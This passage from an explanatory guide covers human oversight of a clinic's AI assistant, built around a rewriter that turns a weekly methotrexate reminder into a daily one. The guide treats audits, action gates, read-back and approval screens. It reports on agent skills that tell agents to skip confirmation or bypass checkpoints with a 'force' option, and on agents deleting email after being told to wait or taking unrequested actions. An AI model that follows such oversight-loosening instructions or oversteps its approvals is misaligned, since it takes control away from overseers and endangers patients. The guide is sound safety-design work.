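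Staff should then audit a random sample of these records. The auditor reads the conversation and writes down the critical fields before opening the rewrite, because a fluent rewrite can influence how someone reads the messages. The sample must include requests that nobody complained about.

Rare errors take a long time to find this way. If one request in 1,000 contains a dangerous error and the auditor reads 20 of the day's 300 requests, it will take about 50 days on average to find one. The rewriter will have made about 15 by then. If all of these errors occur in medicine requests, which number 15 a day, and the auditor reads ten of those and ten others, the average wait falls to five days. To estimate the overall error rate from such a sample, the clinic has to weight each group's error rate by its share of all requests.

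Corrections from users take no extra effort to collect. A patient may write "No, only Mondays", cancel a new reminder within minutes or phone reception. Each is a reason to read the stored conversation and its rewrite. But silent failures prompt none, so a low number of corrections is not evidence of safety. If the chat agent starts stating a reminder's frequency in its replies, corrections may well increase even as harm falls.

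### Retesting after a change

The clinic should repeat the tests whenever anyone changes the rewriter's model or prompt, even slightly. It should also ask the supplier for a fixed model version, or at least for notice of updates. The tester runs the old and new rewriters on the same stored conversations and lists every critical field that the old one got right and the new one gets wrong. Error-free cases from the old version do not count towards the upper bound on the new version's error rate.

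Stored conversations work well for testing a rewriter because the rewriter's input does not depend on its output. They work less well when the chat agent changes. If the new agent asks, "Which day do you take it?", the recorded answer, "8 is fine. Mondays, as always," no longer fits.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) tried to solve this problem for coding agents by building a simulated user from each recorded session. The simulated user had the original person's goals and the conditions under which that person had raised them. A model rated how similar the simulated users' replies were to the real ones on a scale of 0 to 100, giving scores of 53.2 for single replies and 44.9 for three in a row. This simulator was the best of those tested on these recordings, but in 52% of its replays it asked for work that the real user had never requested.

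A simpler simulator, given only a list of goals, asked for something too early in 77.5% of replays. A simulated patient who does this would make the rewriter's task easier, because the whole request arrives at once, with no casual correction to miss. Simulated patients can help the clinic find new failures, but the clinic should not use the rewriter's error rate with them as an estimate of its error rate with real patients.

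### When to switch the rewriter off

Staff will find it easier to stop the rewriter if the clinic has written down the conditions before launch. Reasonable ones would be:

- Someone confirms an error in a critical field that could have caused serious harm.
- Audits find clearly more errors than the tests predicted.
- The supplier changes the model before the clinic has retested it.
- The log stops recording conversations or rewrites.

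The clinic can stop using the rewriter for medicine requests after one dangerous error, even though a single error gives little information about the error rate. For less serious errors, it can set a statistical limit. If testing suggested that 2% of rewrites contain a minor mistake, 200 audited cases should contain about four. Ten or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

The clinic also has to decide what replaces the rewriter. Passing the raw conversation to the planner brings back the errors that rewriting prevented, and the earlier comparison of plans shows how many there are. For medicines, it may be safer to send the request to staff or to a form with a required frequency field. Whoever is on duty needs to be able to make the switch and should have practised it.

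### Finding the people affected

Switching off the rewriter does not cancel the reminders it has already helped create. If a nurse finds a daily methotrexate reminder that should be weekly, the quickest way for staff to find others is to list every methotrexate reminder that repeats more than once a week and compare each with the patient's prescription. They can do this before anyone knows why the rewriter failed. The list should include reminders that patients have since deleted, because a patient may have followed one for several days before deleting it.

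The next search is for the same cause in other requests. Here the rewriter kept the chat agent's suggestion and left out a correction, an error that could also have put an appointment on the wrong day or sent a letter to the wrong person. The developer can run a corrected rewriter on the stored conversations, starting with those handled by the first version that could have had the fault, and compare the results with the stored rewrites. Staff read the cases that differ and a random sample of the others, since the corrected rewriter may repeat some of the mistakes.

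Staff should phone patients who may have taken extra methotrexate without waiting to finish the wider search. They need to ask what the patient has taken and about symptoms such as fever, and involve a clinician at once if the answers are worrying. If the clinic only corrected the reminder, a patient who had already taken a week of daily tablets would not know to seek treatment.

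## Deciding which requests a person must see

Phoning patients afterwards is a last resort. It is much better for someone to stop a wrong reminder before the assistant creates it, but the clinic has too few nurses to read every request, so it has to choose which ones they read.

### Everything, a random sample or a selection

In an invented month, the assistant handles 10,000 requests, 800 of them about medicines. This month is busier than those in the earlier examples, and the nurse now spends three minutes on each case instead of one, to check the patient's record properly. Suppose 2% of rewrites are seriously wrong, whatever the subject.

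| What the nurse reviews | Requests | Hours | Wrong medicine rewrites that reach the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 500 | 16 |
| A random sample | 800 | 40 | 1 or 2 |
| All medicine requests | 800 | 40 | 16 |

Reviewing every request would occupy about three full-time nurses. Reviewing the random sample takes as long as reviewing the medicine requests, and each group contains about 16 wrong rewrites, but most of those in the random sample concern matters such as appointment times.

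At a 2% error rate, the nurse reads 50 requests on average to find one wrong rewrite, which takes two and a half hours with any of the three methods. Selecting the medicine requests doesn't help the nurse find errors faster, but it is worth doing because those errors are the ones that could poison someone.

The clinic still needs its random audits, because they cover requests nobody thought to select. Selecting by subject is also crude. The subject "medicines" includes a question about when the pharmacy opens but leaves out a test result sent to the wrong person.

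### A rule for selecting cases

A better rule starts from the earlier test for high-stakes requests. For each kind of request, the clinic works out how severe the harm from a wrong critical field could be, whether anyone could reverse it, and how much time they would have. It can do this before launch because the answers differ little between patients. Only uncertainty about what the user meant has to be judged in each conversation.

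1. If an error could not plausibly cause serious harm, or if someone would reliably notice and undo it in time, the agent proceeds. When a necessary detail is missing or contradictory, it asks the user first.
2. If an error could cause serious harm that nobody would reliably undo in time, software stops the agent and sends the case to a qualified reviewer. When something is unclear that only the user knows, the agent asks the user before the reviewer sees the case.

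| Request | If a critical field is wrong | Is the intent clear? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When does the car park close?" | A nuisance | Yes | Proceed |
| "Move my flu jab to Friday", with places on two Fridays | A missed appointment that is easy to rebook | No | Ask the patient |
| "Remind me about the blue one" | The wrong medicine, perhaps for days | No | Ask the patient, then send to a nurse |
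| "8 is fine. Mondays, as always" | A possibly fatal overdose | The agent's "daily" conflicts with it | Ask the patient, then send to a nurse |
| "Email my HIV result to this address" | A disclosure that nobody can undo | Apparently | Send to staff who can verify the address |

The word "reliably" excludes the methotrexate reminder from step 1, because the patient may not notice the mistake before taking the tablets. Who counts as a qualified reviewer depends on the request. A receptionist may be qualified to check an address but not a dose.

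When no reviewer is available in time, the agent shouldn't proceed by default. It can tell the patient that it hasn't set the reminder and give a number to call. A message about suicidal thoughts should go straight to the clinician on duty. Out of hours, the agent should immediately show an emergency number.

### What asking the user gains

Asking the user takes no staff time, and experiments show that it can help a lot. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted one or two pieces of information from each of 100 tool-use tasks. Five models had solved 87–100% of the original tasks in at least one of three attempts, but they solved 39–47% when the information was missing. Letting them question a simulated user raised those scores by 21 to 32 percentage points, although no model got back to its original score. The simulated user knew every deleted detail and answered at once, which patients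 may not do.

Models are poor at deciding when to ask for clarification. On programming tasks in the same study, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of trials and gained 22 points, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Vague wording could be worse than missing detail. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a phrase such as "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption, whereas deleting the detail entirely could make them notice that something was missing. Patients often use such phrases, as in "the blue one" or "the usual".

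Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, made it harder for models to decide what to ask by hiding three to five obstacles in each task, including missing values and contradictory instructions. On database questions, four models solved 86–91% of tasks when they had all the information and 5–39% when they had to decide what to ask. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, but resolved only 61% of the obstacles, and nearly half of its questions were irrelevant. The drop in success exaggerates how badly the models chose their questions, because missing a single obstacle fails the whole task and because Trinh and colleagues selected tasks that models could hardly ever solve without asking.

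The share of obstacles that Claude Opus 4.6 resolved fell from 61% to 11% when it could ask questions but could not inspect the database. Most gaps became visible only after the work had begun. A rewriter that runs before any lookup has a similar limitation. If a patient has two methotrexate prescriptions, the rewriter has no record of them and cannot ask which one the patient means. The agent therefore needs another chance to ask later, before it acts.

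But an answer that comes too late helps little. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents missing information at fixed points during their work. On one set of tasks, agents that learned the missing goal a tenth of the way through succeeded 78% of the time, almost as often as agents with complete instructions (80%). Success fell to 50% when they learned the goal three-tenths of the way through, and to 39% at seven-tenths, about the same as when they never learned it (40%). Information about which data to use kept its value until about halfway through.

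The paper's results are milder than its abstract, which claims that any clarification after the midpoint does more harm than none. On programming tasks, models that learned about a missing constraint nine-tenths of the way through still succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% when they never learned about it. In 300 sessions where models could choose whether and when to ask, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked their first question 43% and 50% of the way through on average, if they asked at all. The clinic's reminder takes two steps, so its timing rule is to ask before creating anything.

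Telling a model to ask more questions does not work well. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone led models either to ask about every request or to ask questions too vague to recover the missing information. They instead train a model by rewarding questions whose answers make the correct result more likely. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies a similar test, in which an agent asks only if the answer should reduce uncertainty about the goal and improve its next tool call.

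Asking more questions does not necessarily help either. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that success on programming tasks often levelled off or fell as questions increased, partly because the answers added irrelevant material. Its trained model matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37% with an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

For critical fields, the clinic can have ordinary software trigger the question instead of relying on the model's judgment. The software could do this when the frequency is blank or when the patient's words conflict with the planned action. *iCARE* (Wiratunga, Wijayasekara and colleagues, 2026), a design for health assistants, uses a structured map of medical concepts in this way. If a user asks, "is 140 okay?", the map shows that the number could be a blood pressure, a heart rate or a glucose reading, so the assistant asks which.

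The rewriter's notes can also trigger human review. Sarkar and colleagues had their rewriter record whether a prompt needed no modification, some or a lot, and list its assumptions. An assumption about a critical field would be a good reason to ask a person. A list without one would be only weak evidence that the rewrite is correct, because a rewriter that has mistaken "8 is fine" for agreement to "daily" may not list that as an assumption.

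### Why a confidence score is not enough

Many systems use *deferral* to decide when to involve a person. The software gives each result a confidence score and sends results that score below a threshold to a person. The score might be a probability the model assigns to its own answer, or the share of repeated runs that agree. Scores are *calibrated* if, for example, results scored 99% are right 99% of the time.

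Suppose the clinic has a perfectly calibrated score. Of the month's 800 medicine rewrites, 700 score 99% and 100 score 91%. The first group contains seven errors and the second contains nine. If the nurse reviews only the 100 lower-scoring rewrites, she sees nine of the 16 errors in five hours, while reviewing all 800 would take 40. That would work very well for appointments, but for medicines it would let seven serious errors through every month, even with perfect calibration.

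Real scores can be worse because a misreading often comes with no sign of uncertainty. If the rewriter interprets "8 is fine" as acceptance of the whole suggestion, it has a clear request for a daily reminder. Running it five times may produce "daily" five times, but that agreement shows only that it misreads the message consistently. Trinh and colleagues saw this pattern in OpenAI's models. On database tasks, 76–88% of those models' reasoning failures came from wrong beliefs, and giving the models the option to ask a person changed little because they rarely detected that anything was missing.

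A score from the planner is worse still, because "Set a daily 8:00 methotrexate reminder" is perfectly unambiguous.

Wiratunga and colleagues' design can defer a request when its confidence is low, and it flags any request that fits none of its known intents. The methotrexate request would not be flagged, because it fits the known intent "set reminder". Their experiments tested whether requests reached the right software agent, which does not show how many dangerous requests deferral would catch.

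The clinic can still use a low score as an additional reason for review, but it should not skip the nurse's review because a score is high. Step 2 of the selection rule therefore sends even apparently clear requests to a reviewer.

### What the gate has to read

An *action gate* is a point where software stops the agent until a stated condition is met, often a person's approval. In the clinic, it would sit just before the reminder service. Because the rewrite is short and tidy, it looks like a convenient basis for deciding which requests to stop.

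Suppose the rewriter drops the name of the medicine as well as the day and produces "Set a daily 8:00 reminder." A gate that searches rewrites for medicines finds none, so it lets the request through instead of sending it to the nurse. The patient, who knows what the reminder is for, then gets an alarm every morning.

If this happens in four of the month's 16 seriously wrong medicine rewrites, those four never reach a reviewer. The gate could still recognise the other 796 of the 800 medicine requests, or 99.5%, so a developer who measured only that rate would think the gate worked very well.

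Even if staff audited a random 200 of the 9,204 requests the gate let through, the sample would include at least one of the four in only about one month out of 12.

The gate therefore has to read the raw conversation, where the patient or the agent mentioned methotrexate. It also has to read the proposed action, which can be harmful even when the conversation looks harmless. A patient might write, "Clear out my old reminders," and the planner might include the methotrexate reminder in the deletions. The gate should stop the agent if either source meets the condition for review, or if the two differ on a critical field.

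Even both together can miss "the blue one". The clinic can add a condition for medicines that does not depend on anyone's wording, such as stopping every new repeating reminder for a patient with a methotrexate prescription.

These wider conditions produce false alarms. If they sent the nurse 150 extra requests a month, reviewing them would take seven and a half hours, but the four missing errors would also reach the nurse. Preventing possible poisonings seems worth that time, though the nurse may not catch all four errors.

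### A gate in software and an instruction to ask

A developer could instead write in the agent's prompt, "Ask a nurse before setting any medicine reminder." In a demonstration, this may look identical to a software gate. But the instruction works only if the agent receives it, recognises that it applies and follows it every time, while a software gate holds the action back even when the agent does none of these things.

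Summer Yue's instruction to wait for her approval, described earlier, seems to have disappeared when software condensed the conversation. An instruction that stays in place can also vary in its effect. Pu and colleagues added different notes about the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions. The model asked 266 questions over 300 trials when told that the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when told that the user was busy and should rarely be disturbed. Asking raised its partial credit by an average of 25.6 points in the first case and 16.7 in the second. A sentence about someone's schedule, added for another purpose, could have a similar effect on a medicine check.

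Agents can also receive instructions written by other people, increasingly by loading *skills*, which are reusable files of instructions for particular tasks. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, studied 1.53 million English-language skills from public repositories. They estimate that 5.8%, about 88,000, contain at least one line that loosens human oversight, for example by telling the agent to proceed without asking or to use a setting that suppresses confirmation prompts. In a hand-labelled sample, 70.1% of such lines applied unconditionally rather than only in, say, a test environment.

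Most of these lines are meant to save the author from waiting, but they spread to other agents. About 1% of the distinct wordings account for half of all occurrences, so a few popular files affect many agents. Security scanners offer little protection. The better of the two that Sanko and Tian tested caught 46% of the loosening lines, and 23% of the lines it flagged tightened oversight instead.

The 5.8% figure is approximate because it comes from an automatic classifier. In a test sample, the classifier found 61% of the loosening lines, and 30% of the lines it flagged were not loosening lines. Sanko and Tian also studied the instructions in the files but did not test whether agents follow them. Still, the study gives a reason not to rely on a sentence in a prompt for a medicine check, since a skill installed for an unrelated task may contradict that sentence.

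Sanko and Tian distinguish checkpoints that software enforces from those that rely only on an instruction. A skill can remove the instruction, but it can only get the agent to bypass the software, for instance by telling it to add a "force" option to a command. The clinic should therefore give the agent no such option. The simplest way is to store the password to the reminder service only in the gate, so that the agent can't create a reminder without going through it.

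*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a general version of this arrangement, in which all of an agent's relevant interactions pass through a separate layer of software that can allow an action, block it, modify it or hold it for a person. In the clinic, the gate should block or hold an action rather than modify a critical field, because a modification would be another rewrite that the patient never sees. An approval should cover only the exact action that the nurse read, so if the agent changes the frequency afterwards, the gate has to stop the action again.

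Luo and Leon-Garcia ran their prototype 150 times, with a script approving every request for human review. The runs showed that software can intercept the actions, but did not test how well people would review them. Luo and Leon-Garcia also point out that a check performed by a language model will probably enforce a rule but cannot guarantee it. If a model decides which requests concern a medicine, the gate will hold only the requests that the model flags. Conditions that ordinary code can check, such as the type of action and the patient's prescriptions, are safer for the worst cases.

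### How this relates to levels of autonomy

Published scales of agent autonomy are a shorter way to describe these choices. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What it could look like in the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: directs the work, with help on demand | A nurse enters a medicine schedule while the assistant suggests wording |
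| 2 | Collaborator: plans and works alongside the agent | A patient and the assistant edit a list of appointments together |
| 3 | Consultant: gives preferences while the agent leads | The assistant arranges a visit and asks which day suits the patient |
| 4 | Approver: resolves blockages and signs off consequential actions | The assistant prepares a reminder and waits for approval |
| 5 | Observer: can only watch or switch the agent off | The assistant answers questions about the car park |

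Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. The clinic can therefore run the same model at level 5 for parking requests and at a lower level for medicine requests, which is roughly what the selection rule does.

Their account also gives reason to doubt that approval is the right safeguard for medicines. They consider level 4 best for work with many lower-stakes decisions, and level 1 well suited to high-stakes work that needs expertise. They warn that approvers may lose interest and rubber-stamp requests, and that an agent may not reliably know which actions are consequential. The selection rule reduces the second problem because the agent no longer decides which actions need approval. For methotrexate, the clinic might do better to have a nurse enter the schedule directly, which may take little longer than checking one the assistant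 prepared.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same five levels to sort a company's agents by risk, with stricter controls as autonomy rises. This is sensible, but the levels describe when a person becomes involved, not whether that person sees the raw conversation or only the rewrite.

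## What to show the user and the reviewer

When the gate stops the methotrexate reminder, the patient and the nurse need to see different things, because the patient knows what the request meant and the nurse knows which schedules are dangerous. If the rewriter changes "Mondays" to "Thursdays", the nurse sees a safe weekly schedule, and only the patient can tell that the day is wrong.

The patient should therefore judge whether the assistant understood the request, and the nurse should judge whether the action is safe. The nurse should also compare the action with the patient's messages, since a patient in a hurry may confirm without reading.

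### People trust plans that look right

People often fail to check information even when they have all of it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people working with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and setting an alarm. The agent, which ran on the now old GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, check each action, do both or do neither. Three of the six plans were flawed.

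The clearest result comes from a task with two currency exchanges. The plan put both in one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it left one out. Among people who could not edit this plan, 80–89% trusted it to produce the right outcome, though it never did. On the credit card task, 79–89% trusted a plan that the researchers also rated as flawed. But that plan still led to the right result 72–78% of the time, so trusting it was less of a mistake than the paper's scoring suggests.

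Programmers make similar mistakes with newer agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python tasks and a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed just 28 of 71 of these defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily noticed faulty code when a check failed and a comment pointed out the problem.

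Python beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. The groups were small, but the result suggests that a clinic should choose reviewers for their knowledge of medicines rather than of the software.

In both studies, people could read the full request whenever they wanted. A nurse who sees only the rewrite has less to go on.

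### Read-back to the user

*Read-back* means repeating a request, as the agent understood it, to the person who made it so they can correct it before anyone acts on it. The chat agent's message "Your 8:00 methotrexate reminder is set" is not a read-back, because it comes after the action and leaves out the frequency. A better message would be "Methotrexate, every day at 8:00. That is seven alarms a week. Is this right?"

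Ordinary software should write this message by filling a template with the values it is about to send to the reminder service. If a language model wrote it from the conversation, the patient could read "Mondays" and approve an action that still contained "daily".

In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a language model similarly translates a wish such as "never bring kids shopping" into a logical formula for a planner. They suggest a more advanced version could use a feedback loop with the user to recover from misunderstandings. In their pilot study, people without expertise often struggled to think of questions for the system, so the clinic should show patients its understanding without waiting for them to ask.

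If the patient replies "Yes, Mondays" and the reply also goes through the rewriter, the rewriter could keep the "yes" and lose "Mondays" a second time. Buttons labelled "Every day", "Once a week" and "Something else" avoid this. Choosing a frequency probably also takes more thought than agreeing to one.

Read-back can reveal a wrong day, an abandoned request that the rewriter kept, or a question that it turned into an order. Someone who asked whether to stop taking a medicine before an operation would be surprised to read "Cancel all your medication reminders?" Read-back is weaker against omissions, because the user has to notice that something is missing. A patient who wrote "don't tell my husband" might approve "Send the letter to your home address" without thinking about who opens the post. A fixed line in the template, such as "Who may see this: anyone at your address", would make the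 problem easier to spot.

Air traffic control routinely uses read-back, in which a pilot repeats an instruction and the controller listens for mistakes. Controllers sometimes miss a mistake, which aviation specialists call a *hearback error*. Their error rate would be a poor guide for the clinic, though, because controllers train for this task and a patient may be reading on a phone at a bus stop.

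None of the user studies described here measured how often people miss a wrong read-back, but the clinic could measure it before launch. It could ask 50 volunteers to request a reminder, show them a read-back with the wrong frequency and count how many object. If 40 did, the true share who would object would plausibly be between 67% and 89%. Volunteers in a test may read more carefully than patients at home, so this range could be too high for patients.

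### The rewrite beside the raw conversation

The simplest design shows the nurse the rewrite next to the full conversation. In principle, the nurse can then catch all seven kinds of rewriting error described earlier, because she or he has everything the rewriter had. The nurse still can't learn from this display what the patient never wrote, such as which medicine "the blue one" is.

The nurse has to read both texts and compare them, which gets harder as conversations get longer. *Looks Fine to Me* shows that people can have the requirements available and still not check the work against them. Split screens also divide people's attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents that used websites with manipulative designs. On 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised the agent. But they were watching both the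 agent's written plan and its live actions, and they noticed less of the rest of the page.

### Links from each critical field to its source

Source links save the nurse some of this searching. Beside each critical field, the screen shows the message it came from and who wrote it. "Daily" appears with the chat agent's question, "Daily at 8?", so the nurse can see that the patient never said it. Links work well for catching agent suggestions and invented details, because those fields either link to the agent's messages or have no source message.

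The links can be wrong. A model looking for the source of "daily" might cite the patient's "8 is fine". Ordinary software can check whether the quoted words appear in the conversation and who sent them, but not whether they support the field.

Links also start from the fields in the rewrite, so a condition that the rewriter dropped has no link. The screen can partly make up for this by highlighting any part of the patient's messages that no field cites. This would highlight "Mondays, as always", but it would also highlight every greeting.

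*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for monitoring software that could help here. It tests whether monitors can find important choices that an agent did not show the user, including assumptions and departures from instructions, and point to evidence that the user could check. It does not test whether a busy nurse would read that evidence.

### A separate list of assumptions

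*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that show both why people need a list of assumptions and how it can mislead them. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first, participants used a web-browsing agent with an ordinary record of its steps. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six of the 12 completed attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of those six users noticed.

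The second study compared three ways of presenting an agent's finished work: a flowchart of the steps, a text with links to evidence, and a checklist of requirements with a list of assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized this in nine of 23 cases with the flowchart, 12 with the linked text and 15 with the checklist. Participants used each design on different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Those who wrongly accepted an answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable.

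For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist and assumptions to the full record. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with this display and 35 of 48 with the ordinary one. When they found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the linked display and 271 with the ordinary one. But when they missed an error, their average confidence was higher with the linked display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. With so few participants, all these differences are uncertain.

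The green ticks on the checklist may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. The clinic would make the same mistake if it ticked "Frequency: daily" because the planned action matched the rewrite.

An assumption list suits requests like the one about "the blue one". The screen can show "Assumed: the blue one is the inhaler" separately from what the patient wrote. Because the rewriter can leave a misreading off the list, the screen should label an empty list "The rewriter listed no assumptions" rather than the more reassuring "No assumptions". Two participants in the third study sensibly suspected that a short list was incomplete.

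### Plan preview

A plan preview shows the steps before the agent starts, and often lets the user change them. Developers already work this way. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight work: planning together with the agent, setting controls beforehand, watching the agent live and reviewing its work afterwards.

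A preview of the plan is useful when the rewriter has mistaken the kind of task. For example, a patient who wants to move an appointment can object to a plan that cancels it. The steps in the methotrexate request are correct, so a preview helps there only if it also shows the dosing frequency.

Even a perfect plan can lead to the wrong action. He et al. examined 717 cases in which the plan had the top rating, and 235 still ended with a wrong result. In nearly half of those, the agent had filled in a wrong detail while carrying out the plan. Someone who approved only the plan could not have seen that error.

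Letting people edit plans also has risks. In the currency task, editing raised the success rate from zero to 10–13%, because a few participants split the faulty step in two. But in the alarm task, which is the closest to the clinic's reminder, it lowered the rate. The user wanted an alarm at 7:30 every weekday, with a different time on Thursday, and the agent's original plan was correct. The agent succeeded 95% of the time with no human involvement, and 75% of the time when people could edit the plan but not check the actions.

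Revising plans can also take a long time. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), participants corrected plans for four demanding questions in sessions that lasted 70 to 171 minutes, including a tutorial and surveys. A nurse who finds a wrong frequency in a plan should be able to correct that one field without changing the rest.

### Confirmation before an irreversible step

A confirmation comes later than a plan preview, once the exact action is set, so it can show details that the planner or agent added after the rewrite. In the trip-planning task from *Plan-Then-Execute*, the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Letting people check each action raised the success rate from 6% to only 23%.

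The most relevant evidence for patients comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the study, 113 participants without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day with 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately. A second relied on a model to review each action. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

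The standing rules blocked a smaller share of the unrequested actions than separate approval did, by 20 percentage points. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group.

The published figures also imply how well separate approval worked. At four rules per person, the 140 rules correspond to 35 people. They faced 245 unrequested actions in total and blocked 97, or about 40%. The people who approved every action separately must therefore have blocked about 60%, which means they still let through about four in ten.

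An unrequested action resembles a detail that the rewriter added. If patients approve as readily as Yan's participants did, they will catch some of these errors at the confirmation prompt but miss many. A dropped condition is probably even harder to catch, because the prompt describes only what the agent will do.

### Time to cancel

A delay lets someone stop an action after the agent has scheduled it. For example, an email can wait in an outbox for ten minutes. A reminder already has a delay before it first rings. If the patient makes the request at noon on Monday, the first wrong alarm comes at 8:00 on Tuesday, 20 hours later.

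The clinic has to use the delay to show the patient the upcoming dose, because waiting alone doesn't reveal an error. A text message on Monday evening could say "Tomorrow, Tuesday, 8:00: methotrexate", and a patient who overlooked "every day" might notice "Tuesday".

The cancel button also has to work wherever the message arrives. Summer Yue saw that her agent was deleting emails but could not stop it from her phone. The patient's button should send the cancellation straight to the reminder service instead of asking the agent to stop.

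Unlike an action gate, a delay lets the action go ahead if nobody responds. It therefore depends on someone noticing the mistake, and serious mistakes may be the hardest to notice. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) asked 73 experienced users about failures that can happen when people delegate work to agents. Participants considered the failures they rated as more severe harder to notice. These ratings are opinions rather than measured detection rates, but they are a good reason to use a delay only in addition to the nurse's approval.

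### A poor screen and a good one

A poor approval screen for the methotrexate reminder would contain one line and two buttons:

> Set daily reminder. Approve?
>
> Yes / No

The nurse cannot see which medicine this is or what the patient asked for, so even an expert on methotrexate could not apply their knowledge here.

A better screen puts the conflict first and shows where each detail came from:

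> **Check the frequency: the patient's words do not match this action.**

| Detail | The assistant will set | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Methotrexate | The patient's request |
| Time | 8:00 | Patient: "8 is fine" |
| Frequency | Daily | Suggested by the assistant: "Daily at 8?" Patient's reply: "Mondays, as always" |
| Prescription | No change | Patient's record: once a week, for arthritis |

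> Ask the patient / Correct a field / Reject / Approve (unavailable until someone resolves the conflict)

The warning at the top works like the failed check in the programming study, which people noticed far more readily than hidden defects. If the software misses the conflict and shows no warning, the nurse can still read "Daily" and "Mondays" in the same row. The screen should also link to the full conversation, in case the table is missing something important.

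The extra buttons give a reviewer who finds a mistake a better option than rejecting the whole request. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, four participants asked for an alternative to accepting or rejecting the agent's suggestion. If the nurse changes the frequency to Mondays, the software should read the new schedule back to the patient before creating the reminder.

### Whether people will put up with confirmations, and read them

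*When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested the objection that confirmations annoy people by giving 48 participants long, multi-step tasks. Confirming at points along the way cut task completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants strongly preferred it. In an earlier study by the same researchers, people were dissatisfied when all the checking was left to the end.

The clinic's reminder has only two steps, so an early confirmation saves little rework and may well annoy some patients. For methotrexate, the confirmation still seems worth a few seconds of annoyance.

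Showing fewer prompts does not necessarily save time either. Yan's standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but people did not reliably spend less time overall, including the time they spent setting up the rules.

The other objection, that people approve summaries without reading them, is harder to answer because the evidence largely supports it. In interviews reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they watched an agent less closely as they grew more confident in it. Showing them more of the agent's reasoning did not fully solve this, because they did not always find the reasoning easy to use.

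A better screen can reduce how much people have to read and give them a choice between options when it would be too easy to just say yes. But it can't make a tired nurse pay attention on the fortieth case of the day, so the clinic also has to limit approval fatigue.

### Which designs researchers have tested

None of these studies gave people a wrong rewrite and measured whether a design helped them catch it. The closest tests used other kinds of mistakes.

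| Design | Closest test with people | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read-back | None here; Fouilhé and colleagues only suggest a feedback loop | How often patients correct a wrong critical field |
| Rewrite beside raw conversation | Mitra and colleagues' annotators compared plans with the conversation in view | How many wrong rewrites a reviewer would catch |
| Source links and assumption list | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested them together on wrong answers from a web agent | The effect of each one, and whether they reveal dropped conditions |
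| Plan preview | He and colleagues tested it on flawed and correct plans | Whether people notice a faulty request behind a sensible plan |
| Confirmation | Yan tested it on unrequested actions | Whether people notice a condition missing from the action |
| Delay with cancellation | None here; Chen and colleagues propose interruption and reversible actions | How many people cancel in time |

The clinic could easily test the two screens directly by giving nurses the same set of invented requests, some with wrong rewrites, and showing half the nurses the poor screen and half the good one. It should count the errors each group catches, the correct requests each group wrongly stops, and the time they take. It should also ask the nurses how confident they are, because a screen that makes them more confident without helping them catch more errors could be worse than the plain one.

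## Keeping human review effective

Nurses who take such a test know that someone is watching them. Six months later, after approving thousands of real reminders, nearly all of them correct, they may be reading less carefully than they did during the test.

### Why reviewers approve mistakes

Automation bias is the best-known reason human reviewers miss errors. A nurse may approve a daily reminder despite seeing "Mondays" in the request, because the assistant is right about 98% of the medicine requests in the invented month. Her trust is reasonable, but it leads her to miss the errors she is there to catch.

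*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. If the nurse sees "Daily" first, they may read the patient's messages to confirm it rather than to work out the frequency. Approval fatigue comes from having many requests to review, so it can affect even a reviewer who doesn't particularly trust the system.

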